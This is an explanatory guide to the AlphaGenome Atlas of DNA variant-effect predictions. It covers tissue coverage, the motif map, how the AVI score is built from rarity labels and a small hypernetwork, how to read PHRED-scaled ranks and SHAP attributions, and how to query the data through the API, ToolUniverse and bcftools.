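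The same approach gives a rough estimate of the number of genes scored per variant. Accessibility, histone marks and transcription factor binding should account for about 3,200 of the 12,000 active-allele scores, leaving 8,800 for the 1,225 gene expression tracks, or about seven per track. CAGE and PRO-cap tracks have only one score each, so the RNA-seq tracks must average more than seven. The human genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, or roughly seven per million letters, and other kinds of gene could easily account for the rest. The estimate counts only human tracks and would be lower if the 27,000 also include mouse tracks.

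So the number of values per variant must vary widely around the average of 27,000. A variant in a "gene desert," where there may be no gene to score for a million letters, has far fewer values than one in a gene-rich region but isn't necessarily less important.

The predictions for a variant aren't independent evidence, because they all come from one model and many describe nearly the same thing. If a variant lowers chromatin openness in 40 related blood-cell tracks, that is closer to one prediction than to 40. Agreement between different modalities is more informative, since a drop in binding, openness and expression together suggests a mechanism. But a mistake early in the model's calculation could produce all three.

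### Which tissues and cells the Atlas covers

Google DeepMind says the predictions cover hundreds of human and mouse tissues and cell types. They are based on samples that include whole tissues, primary cells (cells taken directly from a body) and cell lines that laboratories have grown for years.

Each sample has a code from an ontology, a standard catalogue of biological terms. For example, a table in Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring*, a sample program for the API, has a row with the ATAC-seq score for an A>T change on chromosome 3 in "T-cell." The row lists the Cell Ontology code CL:0000084 and the sample type "primary_cell." Tissues have codes from Uberon, an anatomy catalogue, such as UBERON:0001157 for the transverse colon. The table's other columns give the gene, the DNA strand, the transcription factor or histone mark, and the GTEx tissue where there is one.

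The codes let researchers collect all the tracks for one cell type even when laboratories have used different names for it. Researchers still have to choose which tissues to look at. Someone interested in the heart, for example, may have to look up codes for several of its parts as well as for heart muscle cells, and different assays may cover different tissues or cells.

AlphaGenome takes the species as an input, so it can predict how human DNA would behave in a mouse cell. This can be useful when a tissue has been measured only in mice, for example at an early stage of development. However, the proteins that read DNA aren't identical in the two species, so a mouse track is weaker evidence about a human variant than a human track.

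#### Rich and sparse modalities

Tissue coverage depends heavily on the modality. RNA-seq is a routine assay, and GTEx alone has RNA-seq data from dozens of human tissues, but most cell types have no contact map. When Avsec and colleagues studied *TAL1*, they found no contact map for the relevant blood-forming cells, so they used an average over other tissues.

Transcription factor binding has the most tracks, at 1,617, but they cover a small part of the binding that happens in the body. Humans have roughly 1,600 transcription factors, so measuring each one in 200 cell types would take 320,000 experiments, about 200 times the number of binding tracks. If the Atlas has no binding score for a factor in liver cells, the factor may well bind there, because a missing score usually means that nobody supplied the measurement.

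Accessibility data can partly make up for a missing binding track. They exist for many more cell types, and a variant that breaks a binding site often makes the DNA around it less open too. A researcher can look for this drop in openness and then use the sequence to work out which protein's binding site the variant broke.

#### Missing and blended cell types

When a cell type has no tracks of its own, researchers have to find a substitute. T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia, for example, starts in immature blood cells, so for the *TAL1* analysis Avsec and colleagues used common myeloid progenitors, an early kind of blood cell, as the closest match available. The model correctly predicted a rise in *TAL1*, but the researchers could confirm that the substitute worked only because earlier experiments had established the rise.

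Many of the existing tracks combine several cell types. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues) describes the first model as relying mostly on bulk tissues and cell lines. A bulk experiment measures all the cells in a sample together, so it can hide an effect that occurs in only one cell type. Suppose a variant halves a gene's expression in a cell type that makes up 5% of the sample. If every cell type expresses the gene equally, the bulk signal falls by only 2.5%, which would be easy to overlook. If only the rare cell type expresses the gene, the bulk signal falls by half, which is easy to detect.

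Gayoso and colleagues report that the first model also has trouble telling closely related cell types apart. Avsec and colleagues likewise found that it predicts overall expression well, but differences between one cell type and the rest less well. A predicted drop in a gene's expression across most tissues is therefore more trustworthy than a small predicted difference between, say, two kinds of neuron.

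AlphaGenome 2 partly fills these gaps with 3,977 additional tracks built from single-cell data. DeepMind has published AlphaGenome 2 scores for nearly 7 million common variants, less than 0.1% of the number in the Atlas.

#### Gaps in the biology

The Atlas also has no predictions in any tissue for DNA methylation (a chemical mark on the DNA itself) or for the shapes into which RNA folds, because the model has no outputs for them. The model's training data concentrate on protein-coding genes, and Avsec and colleagues list microRNAs, very short RNAs that regulate other genes, among those that need better coverage.

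Cells also use different enhancers in different conditions, such as when an immune cell is fighting an infection rather than resting. If the original experiment used resting cells, the Atlas may show no effect for a variant that matters only during an infection. A low score in the available tracks is therefore not good evidence that a variant is harmless.

### The map of motifs

The scores described so far each apply to a single variant, but the motif catalogue combines the scores of neighboring DNA letters to show which ones act together. Programs that extract motifs from saturation mutagenesis usually work in a similar way, though the Atlas's procedure may differ in its details.

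1. Give every letter a contribution score for a track, by averaging the effects of its three possible changes and reversing the sign. If changing an A to C, G or T lowers openness by 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, the A contributes 1.2. If the three changes have effects of 0.05, −0.02 and −0.03, it contributes nothing.
2. Find short stretches where several neighboring letters have high scores.
3. Line up these stretches from all over the genome and group the similar ones. Each group becomes a motif, described by how often each letter appears at each position and how much it contributes.
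4. Search the genome for other places that fit the motif.
5. Compare the motif with collections of known binding patterns, such as the JASPAR database, to find out which protein probably binds there.

Biologists have searched for motifs by sequence alone for decades, but most of the matches had no function. A given eight-letter pattern should occur by chance about once every 65,536 letters, or some 46,000 times on one strand of the human genome, and a protein may bind at only a fraction of these sites. Contribution scores help identify those sites. If changing the letters of a match has no predicted effect in any cell type, the match is probably a coincidence.

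According to Agentpedia, the catalogue also describes what each motif does in each cell type, such as activating genes, repressing them or changing how open the DNA is. This is possible because the scores cover several modalities. For example, if breaking a motif lowers a gene's expression, the motif normally activates that gene.

The map can help researchers form a hypothesis from a variant's score. A predicted fall in openness is easier to test in the laboratory if the variant is in the middle of a known binding site, because researchers then have a particular protein to look for.

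DeepMind computed the map from the reference genome, so it can miss letters that affect a gene only when another variant is present. Near *TAL1*, Avsec and colleagues found that no single-letter change within 40 letters of the insertion point had a predicted effect on the gene in the reference sequence. Once they added the insertion, the prediction for *TAL1* depended on the new MYB motif and on a pattern resembling the motif of the ETS family of transcription factors. The letters of the second pattern were already in the reference sequence but affected *TAL1* only once the MYB site existed, and the pattern's role is still unknown.

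#### Testing the map with ChIP-nexus

For the Atlas preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested some of the mapped motifs with ChIP-nexus, a higher-resolution version of ChIP-seq. Ordinary ChIP-seq pulls out DNA fragments that are often hundreds of letters long, with the protein attached somewhere along them. In ChIP-nexus, an enzyme trims the loose DNA until it reaches the protein. Its stopping points mark the protein's edges with nearly single-letter precision. This "footprint" shows whether the protein sat on the predicted motif or only near it.

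The team ran the experiment for three transcription factors. Switzerland Omics reports that they saw footprints at the predicted motif sites, including some that differed between cell types.

This is better evidence than another comparison with existing databases, because the team made new measurements at a resolution that matches the predictions. The differences between cell types are especially encouraging, since a list of sequence matches would be the same in every cell. But three factors are a small sample for a catalogue of more than 2,500 motifs, and the model probably learned the best-studied factors best. A footprint also shows only that a protein binds, not whether it activates a gene there.

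#### Opening DNA and switching on genes

Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert of the Stowers Institute for Medical Research in Kansas City used the motifs to sort transcription factors into those that only change how accessible DNA is and those that can also turn genes on or off.

The ability to open DNA is easy to confuse with the ability to activate genes, because active genes and enhancers nearly always lie in open DNA. In an ordinary experiment, a protein that opens the DNA and a protein that then activates the gene often appear at the same place. Researchers can tell them apart by removing one protein at a time, but this is slow and has to be repeated for every cell type.

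A researcher can use the Atlas to compare the predicted effects of breaking each motif. If changes to a motif reduce the DNase-seq or ATAC-seq signal but don't affect expression, the protein that binds it probably only opens the DNA. If they also reduce expression, the protein probably helps activate genes too. Averaging over thousands of copies of the motif makes the result less dependent on any one site.

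Losing a binding site for a protein that only opens DNA might have little effect by itself if other proteins keep the region open. In a different cell type, the same loss could keep out an activator that depends on that protein. A large openness score and a small expression score for the same variant can therefore both be correct.

The sorting is still only predicted. Because AlphaGenome underestimates the influence of distant enhancers on genes, a protein that works mainly at such enhancers could appear only to open DNA. Repeating the comparison using only motifs close to the genes they control would help check for this.

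Zeitlinger and Weilert also co-authored the Atlas preprint, and the Stowers Institute (2026) says its researchers' expertise and feedback helped guide the resource's development. Their study shows what the map is useful for, but it isn't an outside test. An outside test would require removing some of the sorted proteins from cells and measuring openness and gene expression separately.

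## Condensing thousands of predictions into one score

A geneticist with a few thousand candidate variants can't read 27,000 numbers for each of them. The AVI score ranks the variants so that the geneticist can start with the most promising ones. Cheng and colleagues made it by training a second, much smaller model on top of AlphaGenome. This model takes 18 numbers that describe a variant, rather than the DNA sequence itself, and combines them into a single score.

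### Eighteen inputs

| Group | Inputs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | DNase-seq, ATAC-seq, transcription factor ChIP-seq, histone ChIP-seq, CAGE, PRO-cap, RNA-seq, polyadenylation, splicing, contact maps | 10 |
| Amino acid swaps | AlphaMissense | 1 |
| Protein disruption | Stop gained or frameshift; start lost; stop lost | 3 |
| Conservation | PhastCons (470 genomes); Zoonomia alignment (241 genomes) | 2 |
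| Type of variant | Insertion; deletion | 2 |

The ten AlphaGenome features replace about 15,000 comparisons, so each summarizes 1,500 on average. One way to condense them, used for the merged splicing score in the previous section, is to keep the largest effect across all tracks. An average would dilute effects that occur in only one tissue. If a gene's expression changes by 1.5 in one track out of 600 and stays the same in the rest, the largest effect is 1.5 and the average is 0.0025. But variants in gene-rich regions have more scores, so keeping the largest makes them more likely to get a high score by chance.

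AlphaGenome does not predict how well a protein works. If a variant swaps one amino acid for another without disturbing the RNA, all ten AlphaGenome features can be close to zero even if the protein no longer works. AlphaMissense and the three protein-disruption flags fill this gap. The flags come from the Ensembl Variant Effect Predictor, a program that compares variants with known genes. They mark variants that end the protein too early, remove the codon where it starts, or remove the codon where it ends. Frameshifts, in which an indel shifts how the letters are grouped into codons, share a flag with early stops.

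The conservation measures reflect how little a position has changed over mammalian evolution. They are the same for all three SNVs at a position, but the AlphaGenome features can differ between A>C and A>G.

The score for an SNV in non-coding DNA depends on only 12 inputs, the ten from AlphaGenome and the two for conservation. The protein inputs and indel flags don't affect it.

### A formula with adjustable weights

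Let x be the 16 biological inputs and v the two indel flags. According to Switzerland Omics, the model adds three terms:

raw score = (g · x + b) + (w · x + c) + o

The dot means multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. In the first bracket, the 16 weights g and the constant b are the same for every variant. In the second, a small neural network takes x and v as inputs and calculates the weights w and the constant c separately for each variant. This is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights for another calculation. The last term, o, adjusts for insertions and deletions.

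An invented example with only two inputs, splicing and conservation, shows what the second bracket adds. Suppose the fixed weights are 0.5 for splicing and 0.6 for conservation, and b is −1.0. One SNV has a splicing feature of 2.0 and a conservation feature of 0.9. For this SNV, the network sets the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 and the constant to 0.1:

(0.5 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.9 − 1.0) + (0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1) = 0.54 + 1.88 = 2.42

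Another SNV has the same splicing feature, but its position is not conserved at all. Here the network gives splicing a weight of only 0.3:

(0.5 × 2.0 − 1.0) + (0.3 × 2.0 + 0.1) = 0 + 0.70 = 0.70

The same splicing prediction adds 2.6 to the first SNV's raw score and 1.6 to the second's. With fixed weights alone, it would add the same amount to both. An ordinary neural network could also learn that splicing changes matter more at conserved positions, but its result would be harder to trace back to the inputs.

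The network's weights can't be negative. A fall in a gene's expression can be as harmful as a rise, so this constraint makes sense only if the inputs measure the size of an effect and ignore its direction.

The network has two layers of 16 or 32 units each, giving it roughly 900 to 2,300 adjustable numbers in total. It is too small to hold much knowledge of genetics, so almost everything the score reflects about a particular variant must come from the inputs. Cheng and colleagues switched off 40% of the units at random during training to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them.

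They trained many versions with different settings and samples of the data, and chose six. The released raw score is the average of the six results.

### Learning harm from rarity

To train the model, Cheng and colleagues labeled a large set of variants by their frequency in version 4.1 of gnomAD. They didn't use the clinical judgments in ClinVar because geneticists have mostly examined coding DNA, and a model trained on their conclusions would tend to inherit that bias. Variants with a "filtering allele frequency" below 0.1% are labeled "proxy impactful," and those from 0.1% up to 99.9% are labeled "proxy neutral." Variants above 99.9% get neither label, because nearly everyone carries the alternative letter and the reference letter is the unusual one.

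The filtering allele frequency is a cautious estimate of how common a variant is. For each ancestry group, gnomAD calculates the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval, then takes the highest of these limits. Suppose 12 of 10,000 chromosomes in one group carry a variant. The measured frequency is 0.12%, but the lower limit is about 0.07%, so the variant is "impactful" unless another group's limit is high enough to rule that out. Using the highest limit makes sense because a variant that is common in any large population probably does little harm there.

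Natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare, so rarity can stand in for harm. If carriers of a variant have 10% fewer surviving children than other people, the variant's frequency falls by about 10% per generation, and after 20 generations it is at 12% of its starting level. A variant that prevents its carriers from having children disappears in one generation and comes back only as a new mutation. Variants with no effect can drift to any frequency.

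Mutation rate also affects a variant's frequency. A C followed by a G turns into a T roughly ten times as often as a typical letter changes, so the same variant arises independently in more families. Without a correction, the model could have done well in training just by recognizing DNA that mutates easily. Cheng and colleagues therefore balanced the two labels within each of 96 sequence contexts. There are six kinds of letter change if the two DNA strands count as one, and four possible letters on each side, so there are 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 contexts. For example, they balanced C>T changes between an A and a G only against other C>T changes between an A and a G. For indels, which were up to ten letters long, they balanced the labels by length.

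#### Where rarity misleads

Most rare variants are rare because they are young rather than harmful, so many of the "impactful" labels must be wrong. A model trained on these labels will still learn to score harmful variants higher if it can tell them apart from harmless ones by their features, because harmful variants are more likely to have the "impactful" label. Suppose 1,000 rare variants have that label and 1,000 common variants have the other, and that 100 of the rare ones and 10 of the common ones are harmful. Then 90% of the "impactful" labels are wrong, but 100 of the 110 harmful variants (91%) have that label, compared with 900 of the 1,890 harmless ones (48%).

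Errors in the same direction are more serious, because more data doesn't cancel them out. Diseases of later life are the clearest example. The SNV rs6983267, near the cancer gene *MYC*, slightly raises the risk of colorectal cancer, which usually develops after people have had their children. Selection has therefore had little opportunity to remove it, and because it is very common, it counts as "neutral" under the 0.1% rule.

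The variant behind sickle cell anemia would also count as "neutral." Two copies cause a severe disease, but one copy protects against malaria, which has kept the variant common in parts of Africa and elsewhere. Even without such a benefit, selection acts weakly on variants that harm only people who have two copies, because most carriers have one copy and are healthy.

The opposite labeling error can occur for populations that gnomAD covers poorly. A harmless variant that is common in such a population may appear only a few times in the database, or only in people from other groups, and so look rare.

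The labels are based on variant frequency, but frequency is not one of the 18 inputs. A common variant can therefore get a high AVI score if its features resemble those of rare variants. But if a whole class of variants acts mainly in old age, the model is unlikely to learn that the class matters.

Training on laboratory measurements avoids the need for both frequency data and clinical judgments. Geno'X's *Missense variant interpretation* (2026) summarizes work by Kayaalp and colleagues, who did this for missense variants. Their FuncVEP predictors beat 48 existing ones across a range of benchmarks, raising accuracy from 78.8% to 84.6% on functional tests and from 90.1% to 92.4% on clinical ones. This suggests that better labels could improve AVI too, at least in coding DNA. But nobody has made these measurements for most of the non-coding genome, whereas frequency data exist almost everywhere.

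### Reading the PHRED scale

The raw score has no natural unit, so DeepMind also converts it into a rank among all scored SNVs. The rank is on the PHRED scale:

rank fraction = 10^(−score/10)

A score of 20 corresponds to a rank fraction of 10^(−2), or 0.01, which puts the variant at the edge of the top 1%. The score is −10 times the base-10 logarithm of the rank fraction. An SNV ranked 45 millionth out of 9 billion has a rank fraction of 0.005 and a score of 23.

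| AVI score (PHRED) | Share of SNVs with this score or higher | Number of SNVs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 billion |
| 10 | 10% | 900 million |
| 15 | 3.2% | 285 million |
| 20 | 1% | 90 million |
| 30 | 0.1% | 9 million |
| 40 | 0.01% | 900,000 |

Each additional 10 points cuts the group to a tenth of its size. The lower half of the ranking falls within the first three points, which leaves most of the scale for the top, where researchers need to make distinctions.

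An AVI score only ranks a variant against other SNVs. Readers who know PHRED scores from DNA sequencing, where a score of 20 means a 1% chance that the machine misread a letter, could mistake an AVI score of 20 for a 99% chance that the variant is harmful. By construction, 90 million SNVs (the top 1%) score 20 or more, however many of them are harmful. If 9 million SNVs in the genome could cause disease and all of them were in the top 1%, a variant picked at random from that group would have only a 10% chance of being one of them.

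The ranking also covers all possible SNVs, not just the ones people carry, so a clinical team can't directly infer from a threshold roughly how many variants per genome will pass, although Agentpedia writes that it can. A person has about 4 to 5 million variants, and if 1% of them scored above 20, that would be 40,000 to 50,000. The real number should be smaller, because most of a person's variants are common and the model learned to give low scores to variants that look like common ones. A team would have to count the variants above 20 in actual genomes.

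Coding variants could take up a disproportionate share of the top ranks. About 2% of the 9 billion SNVs, or 180 million, are in coding DNA. If half of these scored above 20, they would fill the top 1%. A researcher who cares only about non-coding variants can get a more useful order by ranking them against each other.

CADD, the older genome-wide score, also uses a Phred-style scale, according to Ensembl's *Pathogenicity predictions*. It differs from AVI mainly in its training labels. CADD's developers trained it to distinguish variants that became nearly universal during human evolution from simulated variants. A score of 20 marks the top 1% on both scales, but the rankings are different, so a variant can score high on one and not on the other.

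It's also easy to mix up the raw and PHRED versions of AVI. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026), a paper on an AI system for interpreting SNVs, reports an Atlas AVI score of 0.570 for the colorectal cancer variant rs6983267, "indicating high predicted regulatory impact." On the PHRED scale, 0.570 would place the variant in the top 88%, near the bottom, so it is more likely to be the raw score. During training, a raw score s corresponded to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that a variant was "proxy impactful." For 0.570 this is 64%, a mild lean toward "impactful" in a training set where half the variants had that label. The PHRED score would show how unusual that result is compared with the other 9 billion variants.

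### Crediting the score to its inputs

Two variants can have the same AVI score for different reasons, so DeepMind splits each score into 18 feature attributions, one for each input. These are SHAP values, which adapt a game-theory method for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. The attributions add up to the difference between the variant's score and a baseline, usually the average score over a reference set.

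The two-input example shows the calculation. Take as the baseline a variant with no splicing effect at an unconserved position. The formula gives four raw scores, depending on which of the first SNV's features are present:

| Features present | Raw score |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.90 |
| Conservation only | −0.18 |
| Splicing only | 0.70 |
| Both | 2.42 |

If splicing goes in first, it raises the score from −0.90 to 0.70, a gain of 1.60. If conservation is already there, splicing raises the score from −0.18 to 2.42, a gain of 2.60. The SHAP value for splicing is the average of the two gains, 2.10. The same steps for conservation give gains of 0.72 and 1.72, with an average of 1.22. Together they explain the whole distance from the baseline:

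−0.90 + 2.10 + 1.22 = 2.42

Splicing gets about 63% of the credit, so a geneticist would look at the splicing predictions next. The averaging is needed because the features interact. Splicing adds more to the score when the position is conserved, and averaging splits that extra point equally between splicing and conservation.

Eighteen inputs have 262,144 possible combinations instead of four, so programs often estimate SHAP values from a sample of these combinations or use shortcuts that suit the model. The values mean the same thing as with two inputs, so a negative value still means that the input lowered the score relative to the baseline. For example, a lack of conservation might lower the score of a variant with a strong splicing effect.

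The attributions show how the model arrived at the score, which doesn't always explain the biology. A high value for conservation means that evolution has preserved the letter, but doesn't show what the letter does. A variant whose score comes almost entirely from conservation may disturb something that AlphaGenome can't predict, or may have no effect. A high value for splicing is more useful because it points to a process that a laboratory can test.

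Attribution is also split between inputs that measure similar things. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq both measure how open the DNA is, so the attribution for a loss of openness may be divided between them, and each could look minor next to a single splicing value. It helps to add up the attributions for related inputs before comparing them. Google DeepMind describes the attributions using broader categories like chromatin accessibility, which fits this approach.

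### What one number hides

The AVI score doesn't show which tissue a variant affects. If one variant halves the expression of a gene in the heart and another halves the expression of a different gene in the liver, their scores could be identical, although only the first would interest someone studying an inherited heart disease. The attributions don't show the tissue either, because each covers a whole modality. A large RNA-seq value doesn't show which gene changed, in which tissue, or whether it became more or less active.

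The labels also don't specify a tissue. Selection acts on a variant's overall effect on survival and reproduction, so the model cannot learn that a change is harmless in skin but serious in the retina.

The ARGUS paper describes a system that is meant to identify which transcription factors bind differently because of a variant. A variant's AVI score is the same for every factor, although the Atlas tracks behind it differ. For rs6983267, the factor RAD21 had 16 tracks, with a largest change of 0.107, and SP1 had eight, with a largest change of 0.206. The researchers left the Atlas predictions out of the system's decisions, partly because the AVI score can't help to choose between factors.

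*Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* used AlphaGenome to score five variants that genetic data had linked to ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. One of them, rs79032618, was in the top 1% relative to common variants in six categories of assay, including DNA openness, the histone mark H3K27ac and gene expression. The other variants had weaker predicted effects with different patterns. A single score for each variant could have ranked the five, but the researchers needed the separate predictions to study how each one might act in tissues relevant to the disease.

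Some of the detail lost in the single score was never very reliable. For instance, pooling several kinds of neuron loses less information than it appears to, because the first AlphaGenome had trouble with closely related cell types. The loss is greater when the score hides differences between tissues as distinct as heart and liver.

AVI also inherits AlphaGenome's weakness with enhancers. According to SiliconANGLE, Žiga Avsec said AlphaGenome does better with splicing and with promoters (the DNA where the copying of a gene begins). The small model can learn how much weight to give each input, but it can't recover an effect that AlphaGenome missed. If a splicing variant and an enhancer variant are equally harmful, the splicing variant will probably rank higher. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a variant is harmless when the variant is in a distant enhancer than when it is next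 to a splice site.

Researchers can still retrieve the individual predictions behind an AVI score, because the Atlas stores both, but they have to request them. Zitnik Lab's lookup tool, for example, returns only the AVI score unless the user names other scorers, such as RNA_SEQ or ATAC.

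## Getting and querying the data

The best way to get data from the Atlas depends mainly on how many variants a researcher has and whether they need the separate predictions or only the AVI score.

| Route | What it takes | What it offers | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | A browser | Scores and predictions on screen | A few variants |
| API | Python and a free key | AVI scores and individual tracks | Dozens to thousands of variants |
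| Bulk files | 20.6 to 283.9 GB of disk space per file | AVI scores, attributions and merged splicing scores for SNVs | Whole genomes |
| Google Antigravity skill | Google's agent platform | Atlas queries as one step in a longer task | Mixed analyses in plain language |
| ToolUniverse | Python and the same free key | Ready-made functions for SNVs | Short scripts and other AI agents |

### Choosing a route

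Google DeepMind says the website requires "zero coding skills," so it's the obvious choice for someone investigating a single variant. It is less practical for long lists. At a minute per variant, copying out the results for 500 candidates would take more than eight hours and would likely introduce a few typing errors.

To use the API, a researcher gets a key, installs the Python package with `pip install alphagenome` and writes a short program. The key gives access to both the stored Atlas scores and the live model, which are easy to confuse because both take a variant and return scores.

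The package has changed quickly, so old instructions can mislead. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API*, the package's page for version 0.6.1, covers only the live model. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* queried the Atlas with version 0.9.0. The package now has separate modules for the two models, `alphagenome.models.v1` and `alphagenome.models.v2`. Google DeepMind recommends `v2` for new analyses, but the Atlas holds predictions from the first model, so `v1` is the right module for comparing a stored score with a live one.

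ToolUniverse is a collection of scientific tools for AI agents and programmers, maintained by Zitnik Lab, the Harvard group from earlier sections. Three of its ten AlphaGenome functions read the Atlas: one lists the available scorers, one looks up a single SNV, and one scans a region. Most of the others run the model. The functions are convenient because they take only a few plain arguments, but some choices are built in, such as returning only the 20 strongest results.

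The Antigravity skill lets an AI agent query the Atlas for the user. A researcher could ask for the highest-scoring variants near a gene and have the agent combine them with other data. However, the agent may retrieve the right numbers and misread them. In an early prototype of ARGUS, a small language model called Qwen 2.5 7B interpreted the output of a separate model of protein binding. It reported that a variant caused a "gain in binding" for the transcription factor SP1, but the predicted probability of binding had fallen from 0.007 to 0.0009, and both values were too low to indicate binding.

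Newer language models are much more capable than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it's still sensible to have an agent print the original scores next to its summary. ARGUS goes further and classifies results using ordinary code with fixed rules.

### What the bulk files contain

DeepMind's downloads page has three files, which Switzerland Omics (2026) describes:

| File | Size | What it holds for each SNV |
|---|---|---|
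| AVI scores | 88.5 GB | Raw score and PHRED score |
| Merged splicing scores | 20.6 GB | One estimate of the effect on splicing |
| AVI feature importance scores | 283.9 GB | The SHAP values behind the AVI score |

Together they take up 393 GB, or about 0.04% of the full Atlas, which is about a petabyte. None of them contains the individual track predictions, so a researcher has to query the Atlas to find out, for example, whether a variant is predicted to lower a gene's expression in the colon.

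This split makes sense because few labs could store the full petabyte, and downloading it at 1 gigabit per second would take about three months, compared with about 52 minutes for the three files. But without the full data, outsiders can't easily run analyses that need every track for every variant, such as searching the whole genome for SNVs that affect only one cell type.

Most users need only the first file. It averages just under 10 bytes per SNV, enough for two scores. The splicing file averages only 2.3 bytes. Most SNVs outside genes have no splicing effect, so the file may leave them out or compress long runs of zeros.

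Unlike the API, a local file also lets a hospital research group look up a patient's variants without sending them to an outside server. Because the file doesn't change, another group can repeat the analysis later with the same scores.

### Looking up one variant

The colorectal cancer SNV rs6983267, near *MYC*, is a good test case. The "rs" number identifies it in dbSNP, a public catalogue of known variants. The ToolUniverse lookup doesn't accept rs numbers, so the first step is to find the variant's position and DNA letters in hg38: chromosome 8, position 127,401,060, G>T.

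With the API key stored in an environment variable called `ALPHA_GENOME_API_KEY`, the lookup is:

```python
from tooluniverse import ToolUniverse

tu = ToolUniverse()
tu.load_tools()

result = tu.run({
    "name": "AlphaGenome_atlas_lookup_variant",
    "arguments": {
        "chromosome": "chr8",
        "position": 127401060,
        "reference_bases": "G",
        "alternate_bases": "T",
        "scorers": ["AVI_SCORE", "CHIP_TF"],
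        "top_n": 1617
    }
})
```

`CHIP_TF` selects transcription factor binding. The default `top_n` of 20 would leave out almost all of the 1,617 binding tracks. The 20 strongest results are useful for a first look, but not for judging a particular protein, because its tracks may not be among them.

Gene expression scores produce even longer tables. For chr22:36201698 A>C, the variant from earlier sections, the example in Google DeepMind's *Quick start* scores 37 genes in 667 RNA-seq tracks, giving 24,679 scores. After the program drops tracks from the wrong DNA strand, 14,652 rows remain. The top 20 rows could all describe the same gene in 20 tissues. A researcher who has a gene and a tissue in mind should request the full table and filter it by the `gene_name` and `ontology_curie` columns.

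#### Is 0.570 a high score?

ARGUS retrieved an AVI score of 0.570 for rs6983267 and called it high, but the number is probably a raw score, for the reasons given in the previous section. You can find out which scale a query returns in several ways.

The surest way to tell which score a value is is to find the same SNV in the 88.5 GB file, which has both scores, and see which one matches. The file also gives the PHRED score, which a researcher needs to judge whether the impact is high.

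Without the file, a researcher can check whether the scores are raw or PHRED by retrieving them for a few thousand SNVs and looking for negative values, which only raw scores can have. Across the genome, one SNV in ten has a PHRED score of 10 or more, so a large sample with nothing near 10 almost certainly contains raw scores. Zitnik Lab's `AlphaGenome_atlas_list_scorers` function also reports whether each scorer is signed, meaning that its values can be positive or negative.

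The ToolUniverse functions sort results by the size of the effect, ignoring the sign. That works well for gene expression, where −2 is as interesting as +2. But a raw AVI score of −2 means a variant looks harmless, and sorting by size would place it above a variant with a score of +1.5. Until the scale of the AVI scores is clear, it is safer to request all the results and sort them again.

#### Reading the binding tracks

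Of the four transcription factors that the ARGUS researchers studied, FOXA1 had the largest predicted change at rs6983267, at 0.463. KLF6 had a score of −0.240. If these are raw scores on the log₂ scale that AlphaGenome uses for binding, FOXA1 binding changes by 38% more or 27% less, depending on the sign, and KLF6 binding falls by about 15%.

*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* compares the FOXA1 result with ADASTRA, a database of experiments on cells that carry both versions of a variant, which lets researchers count how often a protein attaches to each. Across 15 experiments, FOXA1 bound the G version more often, with a false discovery rate of 3%. The Atlas prediction is consistent with this, but the paper gives only the size of the predicted change, not its sign. Repeating the query would show whether the Atlas also predicts weaker binding with the T.

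The tissue behind each score also needs checking. FOXA1 has four tracks, and the two that the paper names come from HepG2, a liver cancer cell line, and MCF-7, a breast cancer cell line. Neither line is from the colon, where this SNV affects cancer risk. The KLF6 score comes from a single track in genetically modified HepG2 cells.

### Scanning a region

A scan returns scores for every possible SNV in a stretch of up to 10,000 letters. It can show whether a variant stands out from its neighbors. This query covers rs6983267 and the 100 letters on either side:

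```python
result = tu.run({
    "name": "AlphaGenome_atlas_scan_interval",
    "arguments": {
        "chromosome": "chr8",
        "start": 127400959,
        "end": 127401160,
        "scorers": ["AVI_SCORE"],
        "top_n": 603
    }
})
```

The region has 201 letters, so it has 603 possible SNVs. If rs6983267 has one of the highest scores, or lies in a cluster of high scores, it may sit in a short functional element such as a binding site. If all 603 have similar scores, the AVI score gives little reason to single it out.

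It's best to scan with the AVI score first, because it has one value per SNV. AlphaGenome has 167 human ATAC-seq tracks, so an `ATAC` scan of the 603 SNVs in the same region would produce about 100,000 values. The strongest 20 might come from one SNV in 20 cell types. To see which letters matter in a particular cell type, a researcher would have to retrieve all the values and keep only those for the relevant track.

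To scan a whole gene, a researcher can get its coordinates from the AlphaGenome package. In Google DeepMind's example, the function `get_gene_interval` returns positions 40,991,281 to 41,018,398 of chromosome 19 for *CYP2B6*, a liver gene that helps break down drugs. This interval is 27,117 letters long, so covering it takes three scans and includes 81,351 SNVs. The gene's control elements may lie outside these boundaries, so it can make sense to add some DNA on both sides.

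Regions that include distant control elements can be large. The stretch between rs6983267 and *MYC* is about 335,000 letters long and would take 34 scans, which is still manageable. The whole genome would take about 300,000 scans, so the bulk file is the better choice.

### Annotating a patient's variants

Sequencing labs store a person's variants in a variant call format (VCF) file. Each line gives a variant's chromosome, position, reference letters and alternate letters. Annotating the file means adding the AVI score to each line whose variant has one.

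A person's 4 to 5 million variants are too many to look up one at a time. At ten lookups per second, 4.5 million would take more than five days. Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring* program accepts VCF-style tables, but it runs the model on each variant instead of reading the Atlas, so it suits a short list of candidates. For a whole genome, the AVI file is best, and the free program bcftools can do most of the processing.

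1. Check that the file uses hg38. The header usually names the reference genome. If it is hg19, the previous version, convert the file first.
2. Put the variants into a standard form:

```
bcftools norm -f hg38.fa -m -any -c w patient.vcf.gz -Oz -o clean.vcf.gz
```

The option `-m -any` splits lines that list several alternate versions. `-c w` prints a warning wherever the reference letter in the file differs from hg38. The command also left-aligns indels.

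3. Add the scores:

```
bcftools annotate -a avi.tsv.gz -h avi_header.txt \
  -c CHROM,POS,REF,ALT,AVI_RAW,AVI_PHRED \
  clean.vcf.gz -Oz -o scored.vcf.gz
```

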